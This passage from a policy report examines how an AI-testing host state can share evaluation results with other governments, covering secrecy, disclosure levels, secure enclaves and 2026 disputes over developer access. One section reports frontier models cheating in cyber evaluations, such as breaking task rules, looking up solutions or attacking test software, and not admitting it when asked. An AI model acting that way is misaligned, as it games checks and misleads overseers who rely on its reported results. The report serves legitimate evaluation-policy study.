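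This appears to contradict the official's statement in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, which American rules allow under certain conditions even after someone has requested the document. It may also contain only a few classified passages, or the government may be claiming that more is classified than actually is. Bot Mutiny, a small website that examined the government's letter and list of records, found no court ruling on the claims.

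Not knowing the threshold may be as serious a problem for a foreign government as not knowing the scores. If it hears that the United States has designated a model as "covered", it cannot tell whether the model can break into a hospital's computer systems or only into a badly protected website. If it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the model scored below the threshold, the developer never offered it for review, or the result is secret. In September, the United States also asked developers to make British testers wait for new models. This creates a separate problem, because a host without the model has no result of its own to report.

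### Nuclear, cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

The states best able to test for weapons-related dangers are often those with weapons programmes and large intelligence services. Their classified knowledge helps them write realistic tests but also restricts what they can report. A state without this knowledge could report everything it found but might not know what to look for. The severity of this problem differs greatly from one danger to another.

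Classification limits sharing most when evaluations concern nuclear weapons. Only a few governments know which information would really help someone build a bomb, and American law restricts that knowledge permanently. A state receiving evaluation results can hope for a general conclusion at best.

Only some expertise in cyber-attacks is secret. Intelligence agencies know of software flaws and attack methods that nobody else does, but private companies and universities also have excellent hackers, and evaluators can build a demanding test without state secrets. On 1 December 2026 the British institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest test, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Any government could read and act on these results. The institute named the models, explained that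 the network had no human defenders and that the models had no safeguards against misuse, and called the result a minimum estimate of their abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

The next day, three American agencies announced a different kind of cyber finding. AI developers had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption methods in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies concluded these posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not say which methods were affected. A foreign central bank could not tell from this whether to replace its own encryption first. The agencies may have had a good reason to withhold the details, which might help attackers before anyone has repaired the systems. The two announcements suggest that a state can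 often publish how capable a model is at hacking, but must be more careful with the particular weaknesses it has found.

The dilemma is weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Scientists publish much of the relevant knowledge in journals, and the United States has no biological counterpart to Restricted Data. Governments do hold classified intelligence about which groups have tried to make which agents, but university biologists can write serious test questions without it. The law does not always require evaluators to withhold such questions. They usually do so because publishing them could help a terrorist or spoil the test. A host that had written its own questions could therefore decide for itself whether to show them to a trusted partner.

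Classification restricts sharing least for tests of loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The best evidence is logs of agents' actions, models' raw reasoning and studies of their internal workings. Developers hold most of this material, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have done much of the testing without support from a weapons programme. After the British institute's own agents went beyond their task in July, it was able within weeks to name the models and describe what they had done. A government may, however, classify the details of an incident that affects its own systems. Otherwise, a state that wants to receive evidence about loss of control will usually need a company's permission. A country with few state secrets could host these tests about as well as a nuclear power if developers gave it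 enough access.

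## What can be shared without disclosing secrets

A host that has to keep part of a report secret can often still share the rest. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which predates the institutes, suggested sharing knowledge of especially hazardous capabilities with trusted parties first, as companies already do with reports of cyber-attacks, and publishing it only if analysis found no harm in spreading it further. It left open which kinds of information to share. Thurnherr gives a fuller answer in a 2025 paper on what the British and American institutes should share with the international network.

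### Two questions and three classes

Thurnherr starts with information that would help the network's members agree about risks, trust one another or get more work done. She then asks whether the information contains anything proprietary, such as a developer's trade secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear.

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default, which she calls a "no brainer". If either answer is yes, she calls the information "high trust", and the institutes should keep it from the network for now, although they might give it to a trusted ally. Everything else is a "gray area", where the institutes decide case by case according to their countries' priorities.

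| Class | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts, results of pre-release tests if shared after release, results of tests run after release |
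| Keep from the network | Results of pre-release tests if shared before release, access to unreleased models, developers' trade secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

A standard might require evaluators to try several prompts before they conclude that a model cannot do something. A detailed method would also include the prompts that worked, which a criminal could use. The class of pre-release test results depends on when the institute shares them. Before release, a leak could help a developer's competitors or a rival state, and could lead the developer to stop cooperating. After release, these risks shrink, but a very detailed result could still upset the developer.

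Thurnherr wrote the framework from the point of view of the institutes that share information, so it does not account for how urgently a receiving state might need it. The most useful thing a host can provide is the result of a pre-release test, early enough for governments to prepare, but the framework would keep such results from the network. Under her exception for trusted allies, a host could share them through a separate agreement with each receiving state, but it would then have to trust every one of those states with its most sensitive findings.

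### Cases the framework leaves open

*Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the kind of standard that Thurnherr wanted the institutes to share by default. It covers only existing automated tests and leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, uplift studies and how to build new tests. The stated reason for this scope is that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, although detailed methods in some of the omitted areas could help an attacker.

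Release no longer happens on a single date. Claude Mythos Preview went to selected organisations but not to the public, and AISI published its test results within a week of the announcement. Those results fall in the gray area if the announcement counts as release. Otherwise, Thurnherr would have kept them from the network. Models also change after testing. AISI got much higher scores when it later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and it warned that later versions of the same model can change its estimates without a new release.

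Open-weight models are easier to classify because their developers have already published the weights, which a closed developer would most want to protect. In July 2026 the British and American institutes released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to AISI, the assessment found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than leading closed American models. The American centre had reportedly stopped publishing its own assessments by then. Because the finding favoured American companies, its release is poor evidence that the two governments would have published one unfavourable to them.

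AISI's account of its own testing incident that summer also fits none of the classes well. Thurnherr's class for incidents covers break-ins at developers, not accidents in which a developer's model misbehaves during an evaluator's tests. Other evaluators would have learned more from a log of every command than from the account AISI published, but attackers would also have had more to copy. AISI's approach is close to Thurnherr's suggestion that institutes might share less detailed incident reports.

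Thurnherr expected to revise the framework often, because the two institutes might lose their information advantage and the network might change. Both have happened, at least in part. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which put Britain in the position of a receiving state for that model. The UK government announced that the network has refocused on the science of measurement, which makes it a good place to agree on standards but probably a worse one for exchanging results about unreleased models. Thurnherr also assumed that Britain and the United States had similar interests in sharing, but by the autumn of 2026 one was publishing detailed findings while the other kept its assessments inside the government.

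### A scale of disclosure

Thurnherr noted that the level of detail affects the risk of sharing a result, but she did not classify results by detail. AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows what a reader learns from each additional level of detail.

The test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

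| Level of disclosure | What the host would report | What the receiving state still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The model can carry out a complete attack on a company network | How often it succeeds |
| Verdict with confidence | It certainly can, but its success rate is very uncertain | The measured rate, and how far the model got when it failed |
| Scores | It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps | Whether the simulated network resembled a real one |
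| Method and scores | It also had a large computing budget and faced no defenders | Whether it reached the goal in the intended way |
| Full transcripts | Every command and reply in all ten attempts | Whether the host ran other attempts and left them out |

Ten attempts are a small sample, so three successes leave the model's true success rate uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%, assuming that every attempt had the same chance of success and none affected another. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes in ten would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. A reader given only a verdict would not know that the model might succeed once in fifteen tries or twice in three.

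That difference matters more to some governments than to others. At a 7% success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about an even chance of getting in at least once. At 65%, the same attacker is almost certain to get in. A power company that expects a determined attacker should therefore strengthen its defences in either case, and it would need only the verdict to decide that. An insurer estimating losses across thousands of small firms would need the scores and the interval.

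Comparing scores without their intervals can mislead. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the earlier version. But if the true success rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

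The method matters as much as the score. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. On the other hand, the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

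The first version's failure on "Cooling Tower" is an even better argument for disclosing the method. The simulation is about industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in a section of ordinary office computing. A host that reported only "failed the industrial test" would have been accurate, but a water company could easily have drawn false comfort from that report.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32-step test "The Last Ones" in enough detail for other evaluators to understand the score. It groups the steps into nine milestones and explains that the software condenses earlier work so that a long attempt can continue. For the joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024) explained how its agent worked, how many attempts it made and how it calculated uncertainty. Evaluators can therefore publish their methods and scores, at least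 when their questions contain no state secrets.

Transcripts are useful mainly because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the test software. According to The Decoder, every model AISI checked cheated in some cyber runs, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models did not reliably reveal the cheating.

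AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and knows of no successful cheating in its published figures. It warns that such checks may work less well on more capable models. The American centre, CAISI, searched its older transcripts and found that models had succeeded in cheating, for instance by looking up walkthroughs of hacking exercises. A government with only the test scores could not have detected the cheating itself.

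But transcripts also contain almost everything someone might want to keep secret, including the questions, the elicitation methods, the model's reasoning and sometimes a working attack. Even a leak that didn't endanger the public would set AISI back, because it spent thousands of hours building its tests and would have to replace any questions that leaked.

### Summaries and liaison staff

The simplest technique is a declassified summary, in which the agency that owns the secret rewrites its finding so that nothing in the summary needs protection. If a model can disable a common water-pump controller, the summary might name the controller and recommend a fix but omit how the model got in. Once the agency has cleared the summary for release, the host can share it with new recipients without asking for consent each time, which removes much of the delay that originator control causes.

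AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how useful a summary of many tests can be, although it is not a declassified document. It combines results for models released between 2022 and October 2025 into trends that a general reader can follow. A minister could use it to plan a budget for cyber defence, but a hospital deciding whether to allow a particular model would need a summary that names the model and version.

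A state that receives a summary cannot see what was left out, so it has to trust both the agency and the host. It can partly address this by sending a liaison official whom the host clears to read the originals on its premises, and who reports home on whether the summaries are fair. The nearest published precedent is probably the 2024 partnership between Britain and the United States, which provided for "expert talent transfers" between the two countries' institutes. The United States would still have to agree to let a third country's official read American material.

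A liaison officer would not have to read everything. Suppose the host has sent 20 summaries and distorted three of them. An officer who picks five at random to compare with the originals has a 60% chance of selecting at least one distorted summary. Picking ten raises the chance to 89%. This check is much better than counting how often the host raises an alarm, but it works only if the officer chooses the files and the host cannot swap the originals.

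An officer posted to the host would return with a judgement but no evidence, and might soften that judgement to stay welcome. Even so, a country that can afford only one expert might learn more by sending her there than by giving her a small institute at home.

### Substitute tests and the nuclear classifier

An unclassified substitute test uses questions from open sources, and evaluators expect its scores to correlate with those on a secret test. The agency gives both tests to the same models. If models that do well on one also do well on the other, the agency can tell partners how closely the scores agree without showing them any secret questions. A receiving state with a few evaluators can then run the substitute test itself, so it does not have to trust the host for the score.

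It does have to trust the agency about the link between the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who use an indirect measure to gather evidence that it relates to the danger. Only the agency can gather that evidence for a classified danger, and it would have to do so again for new models because the link may not hold for them. For example, a developer might train a model on the open questions and raise its score without changing its ability to help with a weapon.

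Governments can also build secret knowledge into a tool. The best-known case is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that Anthropic built with the NNSA to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had begun using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy or medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some innocent, so that it did not have to show the government its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports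 that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so probably only about 80 were innocent. With so few, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of innocent conversations could still raise no false alarms. In ordinary traffic almost every conversation is innocent, so even a 1% rate would produce far more false alarms than real warnings.

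Anthropic found that the classifier raised false alarms in real use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, reviewing several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the company had switched it on. These results are encouraging, though they come from the company that built the tool.

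The classifier has a clear advantage for a receiving state because it can reduce misuse in every country where Anthropic runs it, without revealing secrets to anyone abroad. But it monitors users and does not measure whether a model could help them build a bomb. A government could extend the idea with a tool that grades a partner's test transcripts. It would have to limit how often the partner used the tool, because someone who submitted thousands of slightly different texts could gradually work out which details affect the grade.

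### Secure hardware

A secure enclave can hide the tests from the developer and the model from the tester. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software that is running, and outsiders can compare this with the fingerprint of the software they expect. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties who do not trust each other can use this for a test:

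1. One side starts the enclave. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and both upload their code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
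5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

OpenMined's 2024 trial with the British institute and Anthropic was tiny. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology data set stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that it protected no real secrets.

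Tests involving real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used unpublished questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The Singapore test is close to what a receiving state might want, because the institute tested a foreign company's model on a local concern without showing the company its questions.

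The protection normally fails only if the chip maker and the cloud company work together against the user. In these trials, however, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Gemini's code used Google's own functions, which the project could not replace in time, so the evaluators could not check all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), by Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind, states without qualification that Google cannot see the test prompts. That is probably true, but an evaluator still has to trust Google for part of it.

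A neutral cloud provider and software that outsiders can rebuild would remove much of this problem. Scale is a harder problem because the largest models need many graphics chips, and the timing of traffic between them could reveal how a model works. The 2026 trials used a single chip. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Both trials used prompts and answers, whereas a test like "The Last Ones" would need a simulated network inside the enclave. An agent that needs the open internet could not run in a fully sealed enclave.

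A host could use the same hardware to back its reports with a signed fingerprint, which can show a receiving state that the host ran the agreed test and not an easier one. The fingerprint cannot show that the questions were good, or that the developer uploaded the same model it sells to customers. Standards for such records do not yet exist, although NIST plans to use a collaboration with OpenMined to inform voluntary ones.

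### Less evidence, more trust

A government that receives only a verdict has to trust that the host ran a good test, read the result correctly, reported it honestly and judged the risk as that government would. Sharing more detail reduces this reliance on the host. Scores let the government judge the risk itself, a description of the method lets its experts assess the test, and transcripts let them check how the host read the result.

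A host cannot prove that it has reported honestly by sharing material it chose itself, because that material cannot show that nothing is missing. For example, ten genuine transcripts with three successes look the same whether the host ran ten attempts or forty. The receiving state needs a check the host does not control, such as a liaison officer who can freely choose which files to read, a signed record of every run, or a second institute that repeats some of the tests.

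More evidence also helps only recipients who can interpret it. If a ministry has no evaluators, it has to trust someone else to read the full transcripts it receives. Even specialists need software to follow attempts as long as those on "The Last Ones", and AISI has released a free tool for this, Transect.

Asking for too much could also leave the receiving states with no evidence at all, because a developer that expects its model's transcripts to reach ten governments may refuse to lend the next model. A host could reasonably give all the receiving states the scores and the method, but show transcripts only to one or two partners with the staff to read them. The other states would have to trust those partners as well as the host, but the host's experts and the partners' experts would both have to misread a result before any government acted on the mistake.

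## Where developers give access, and who decides

A host can report on an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. No law in Britain or the United States requires developers to give access, so a developer can choose its access jurisdiction, the country whose institute may run the tests.

### The British dispute of 2024

Developers used that freedom within months of the British institute's opening. In spring 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the institute test them. Anthropic had also released models that March without giving the institute early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on ways to run such tests, but called them "very difficult to implement".

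Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models. The committee thought a refusal broke an agreement made at the November 2023 AI summit. Others argued that the summit's published summary had never clearly committed companies to submit their future models.

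The dispute is over, since the British institute, AISI, later tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the British government still does not say which developers refuse access. In January 2026 it faced a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government gives no running commentary on models under test. A receiving state would need to know at least whether its host had seen the model.

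### How much of the model a tester sees

Developers can give a tester anything from a few days of questions and answers to full control of the model's internal parameters. A tester who has only the commercial version faces its safeguards and limits on the number of questions, which may leave too few answers for reliable statistics, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Access to the model's outputs, known as black-box access, at least lets the tester find some dangers before release if the developer gives it early.

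A developer can also supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests, with the filters around it switched off. The tester still sees only outputs, so Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access too. Access to the model's raw reasoning can also show the tester whether a poor answer was a refusal or a real failure. However, a dishonest tester could use this version for a cyber-attack without having to steal anything.

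Grey-box access lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities make measurements less noisy, but they can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the model's internal states and retrain it. The evaluator can then look for dangerous abilities that no prompt has brought out, but this access also makes theft and tampering easier.

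Testers need information and time as much as they need access to the model. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days. A tester with more time can design tests for the particular model and rerun them after finding a bug. But developers have to assign staff to a longer test and may have to move a release date.

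Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with little information for minor updates, and grey-box access with substantial information for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. They would reserve white-box access mainly for the largest jumps in capability and for cases where the release decision depends on the results. A host would therefore need the deepest access to the models that developers have most reason to protect.

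Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access in a matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence and security institute RUSI. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and universities. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps someone cause the harm considerably more easily, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly.

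| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassed safeguards | Use in real attacks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading the answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the internal workings | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internal workings | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | No rating | Medium | Low | High |

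These are four of the matrix's rows and half of its columns. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internal workings is the riskiest kind of access, and that questions and evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk. But all access carries some risk, since someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a rough copy of the model. The first row has a high rating for bypassed safeguards, but looking for such bypasses is a large part of a tester's job.

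The last row is directly relevant to a host that reports to other governments. Attackers may learn from a test report where the model's defences are weak, although nobody can steal the model through the report.

The ratings are the experts' judgements, not measured frequencies. Google, a developer with an interest in the answer, supported the work. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government institute may have better security than a small company, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies. A developer would probably find it harder to sue a foreign state over a leak than to sue a contractor.

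### What makes a jurisdiction attractive

Developers' engineers can meet evaluators more easily in a country where the company already has an office. The government there also has more leverage, because a company with staff and investments in the country has more to lose from a quarrel. Clegg's preference for the American institute fits this pattern, since Meta is American. Google DeepMind is a partial exception among the large developers, because its headquarters are in London but its parent company is American.

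Trade secrets are a reason to choose few testers and to choose them carefully. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A single host would work with all of them, so this risk would be greatest there. However, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, a careful institute may add little to the risk of theft by a hostile state, though it could still leak secrets to a competitor.

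A developer can benefit from giving a skilled tester access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, with configurations that the public never saw, and with internal security information. Ticong reports that they also attacked early versions of its safeguards and that Anthropic changed its defences in response. A less capable institute could not have given the company the same expert help with its product.

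Developers face less legal risk when they give access to a tester without regulatory powers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. If AISI finds a weakness, it discusses it with the developer's engineers and may publish an embarrassing result, whereas a regulator may be able to demand changes or impose a fine. The institute with the most access may therefore belong to a government that can do little about the weaknesses the institute finds.

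Commercial goodwill is the hardest motive to separate from the others. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access may help a company win public contracts. Britain has less to spend but is also a customer and partner. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to support a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The same package gave AISI another £120 million of public money. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, noted that Anthropic's head of international affairs, Matt Clifford, previously advised the prime minister on AI. A government that accepts large gifts from the companies it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though none of this shows that AISI has softened a finding.

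Companies rarely explain these choices in public, so most of this is inferred from their interests and behaviour. Clegg's remark, which was about repeated work, is unusually direct evidence.

### Would developers welcome a single point of contact?

Developers might welcome a single host because each would have to go through the process of admitting a tester only once. Every new tester needs logins that expire, secure handling of results, legal agreements and staff at the developer to answer questions. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers may not have enough people with experience of such arrangements.

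A single point of contact saves a developer from negotiating separately with, say, ten governments, which would take its lawyers a long time. Anthropic's talks with the European Union show how slow even one negotiation can be. In late May 2026, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and American restrictions complicated the talks. The European Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

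But Clegg wanted fewer testers and named the one he preferred, which is different from accepting a host chosen by other governments. If several institutes competed to be the point of contact, developers could take their models to the most lenient one.

Suppose receiving states accept an all-clear from any of three institutes. When a model has a dangerous ability, the first institute misses it 10% of the time, the second 20% and the third 40%. If the developer chooses the institute and always picks the third, the states miss the danger twice as often as they would if they appointed the second as their only host. To avoid this, the states would have to choose the host themselves and refuse to accept another institute's all-clear in its place.

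A developer may still want a thorough tester, because it would usually rather hear about a flaw from AISI in private than from a newspaper after release. Its ideal tester might report fully to its engineers and disclose little to anyone else. For receiving states, such a host would be little better than an incompetent one. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that oblige evaluators to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. A host's contract would also need a deadline for telling the receiving states.

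Once a host is chosen, a developer can still leave it after a critical report. If a harsh report carries a 25% risk that the developer will withhold its next four models, the host loses one future test on average for each harsh report. The host would probably still report a model that could help make a weapon, but it might be tempted to play down a lesser fault. The threat to withhold models works best if nobody sees the developer carry it out, so a host could weaken it by publishing a list of the models it asked for and did not get. Britain's policy of giving no running commentary would rule this out.

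A group of governments would also have more bargaining power than one. A company might ignore the displeasure of a single small country, but it would hesitate to annoy ten customers at once. The ten would have this advantage only if they agreed in advance on how to treat a developer that withdraws.

### What a legal duty would change

A law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it. Britain has not ruled this out, and the EU already has powers to demand access, which its AI Office would have to use.

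With such a duty, a developer could no longer refuse a test and sell the model in that country anyway. It could still delay its launch there or skip the country altogether, and a small market would have little protection against either. If ten receiving states imposed the same condition and accepted the same host's test, the developer would lose much more business by skipping them all.

The law would also have to specify how deep the access must go. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose their three levels partly to fill that gap. Without such a definition, a developer could obey the law by offering the commercial version of its model for four days. Even a precise law could hardly force a developer's engineers to be helpful, and AISI's experience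 suggests that their help improves the tests.

A British rule about models on the British market might also not cover models that a developer never sells there, such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to selected American organisations. A stronger law could require developers to give access to such models as a condition of doing other business in Britain. But if a developer's home government told it not to share the model, it would have to break one country's rules, and it would probably obey the government that can shut it down.

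### The home government's power over access

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could impose such a choice. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. RUSI reports that the stated grounds were national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans.

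Four days later the British government told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early access had helped Britain find risks but did not protect it from losing the models afterwards. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. AISI was testing the model again by late July.

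In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

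Formally, this was a request. The president's executive order of early June had promised a voluntary process and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because its rival had just lost all its customers for a model overnight.

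By August the government was reportedly deciding who could join the developers' early-access programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes this to CNBC, which cited two unnamed sources. An administration official denied it, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be partly true if the companies formally decide but prefer not to refuse the government.

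### The dispute of September and October 2026

The clearest test of who controls access came that autumn.

- 1 September: Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use it.
- 9 September: The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes British fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.
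- 10 September: The European Commission confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1 either.
- During September: AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's latest model. He stressed that it still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, Mint reported.
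- 22 September: Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- 24 September: Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.
- 11 October: The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
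- 12 October: Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Named people or organisations have confirmed that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 in September, that it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October. Accounts of the American request, the reason for it and its reversal all come from press reports with unnamed sources. Butcher relays the Telegraph's account that Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal and that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan came close to confirming that there had been talks when, according to The Indian Express, he said he was confident of testing the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

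The announcement of 12 October is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model Narayan named came from Google. On 1 December, AISI published results for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against misuse switched off. This is better evidence that access to OpenAI's models had continued or returned, because AISI could not have got that version without OpenAI's help. The results do not show whether AISI had the model before release, and it remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

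It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld that model. Some British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some later reports attribute the exclusion to the White House request, but that request became public more than three weeks after the launch, and Politico's account does not establish when officials first made it.

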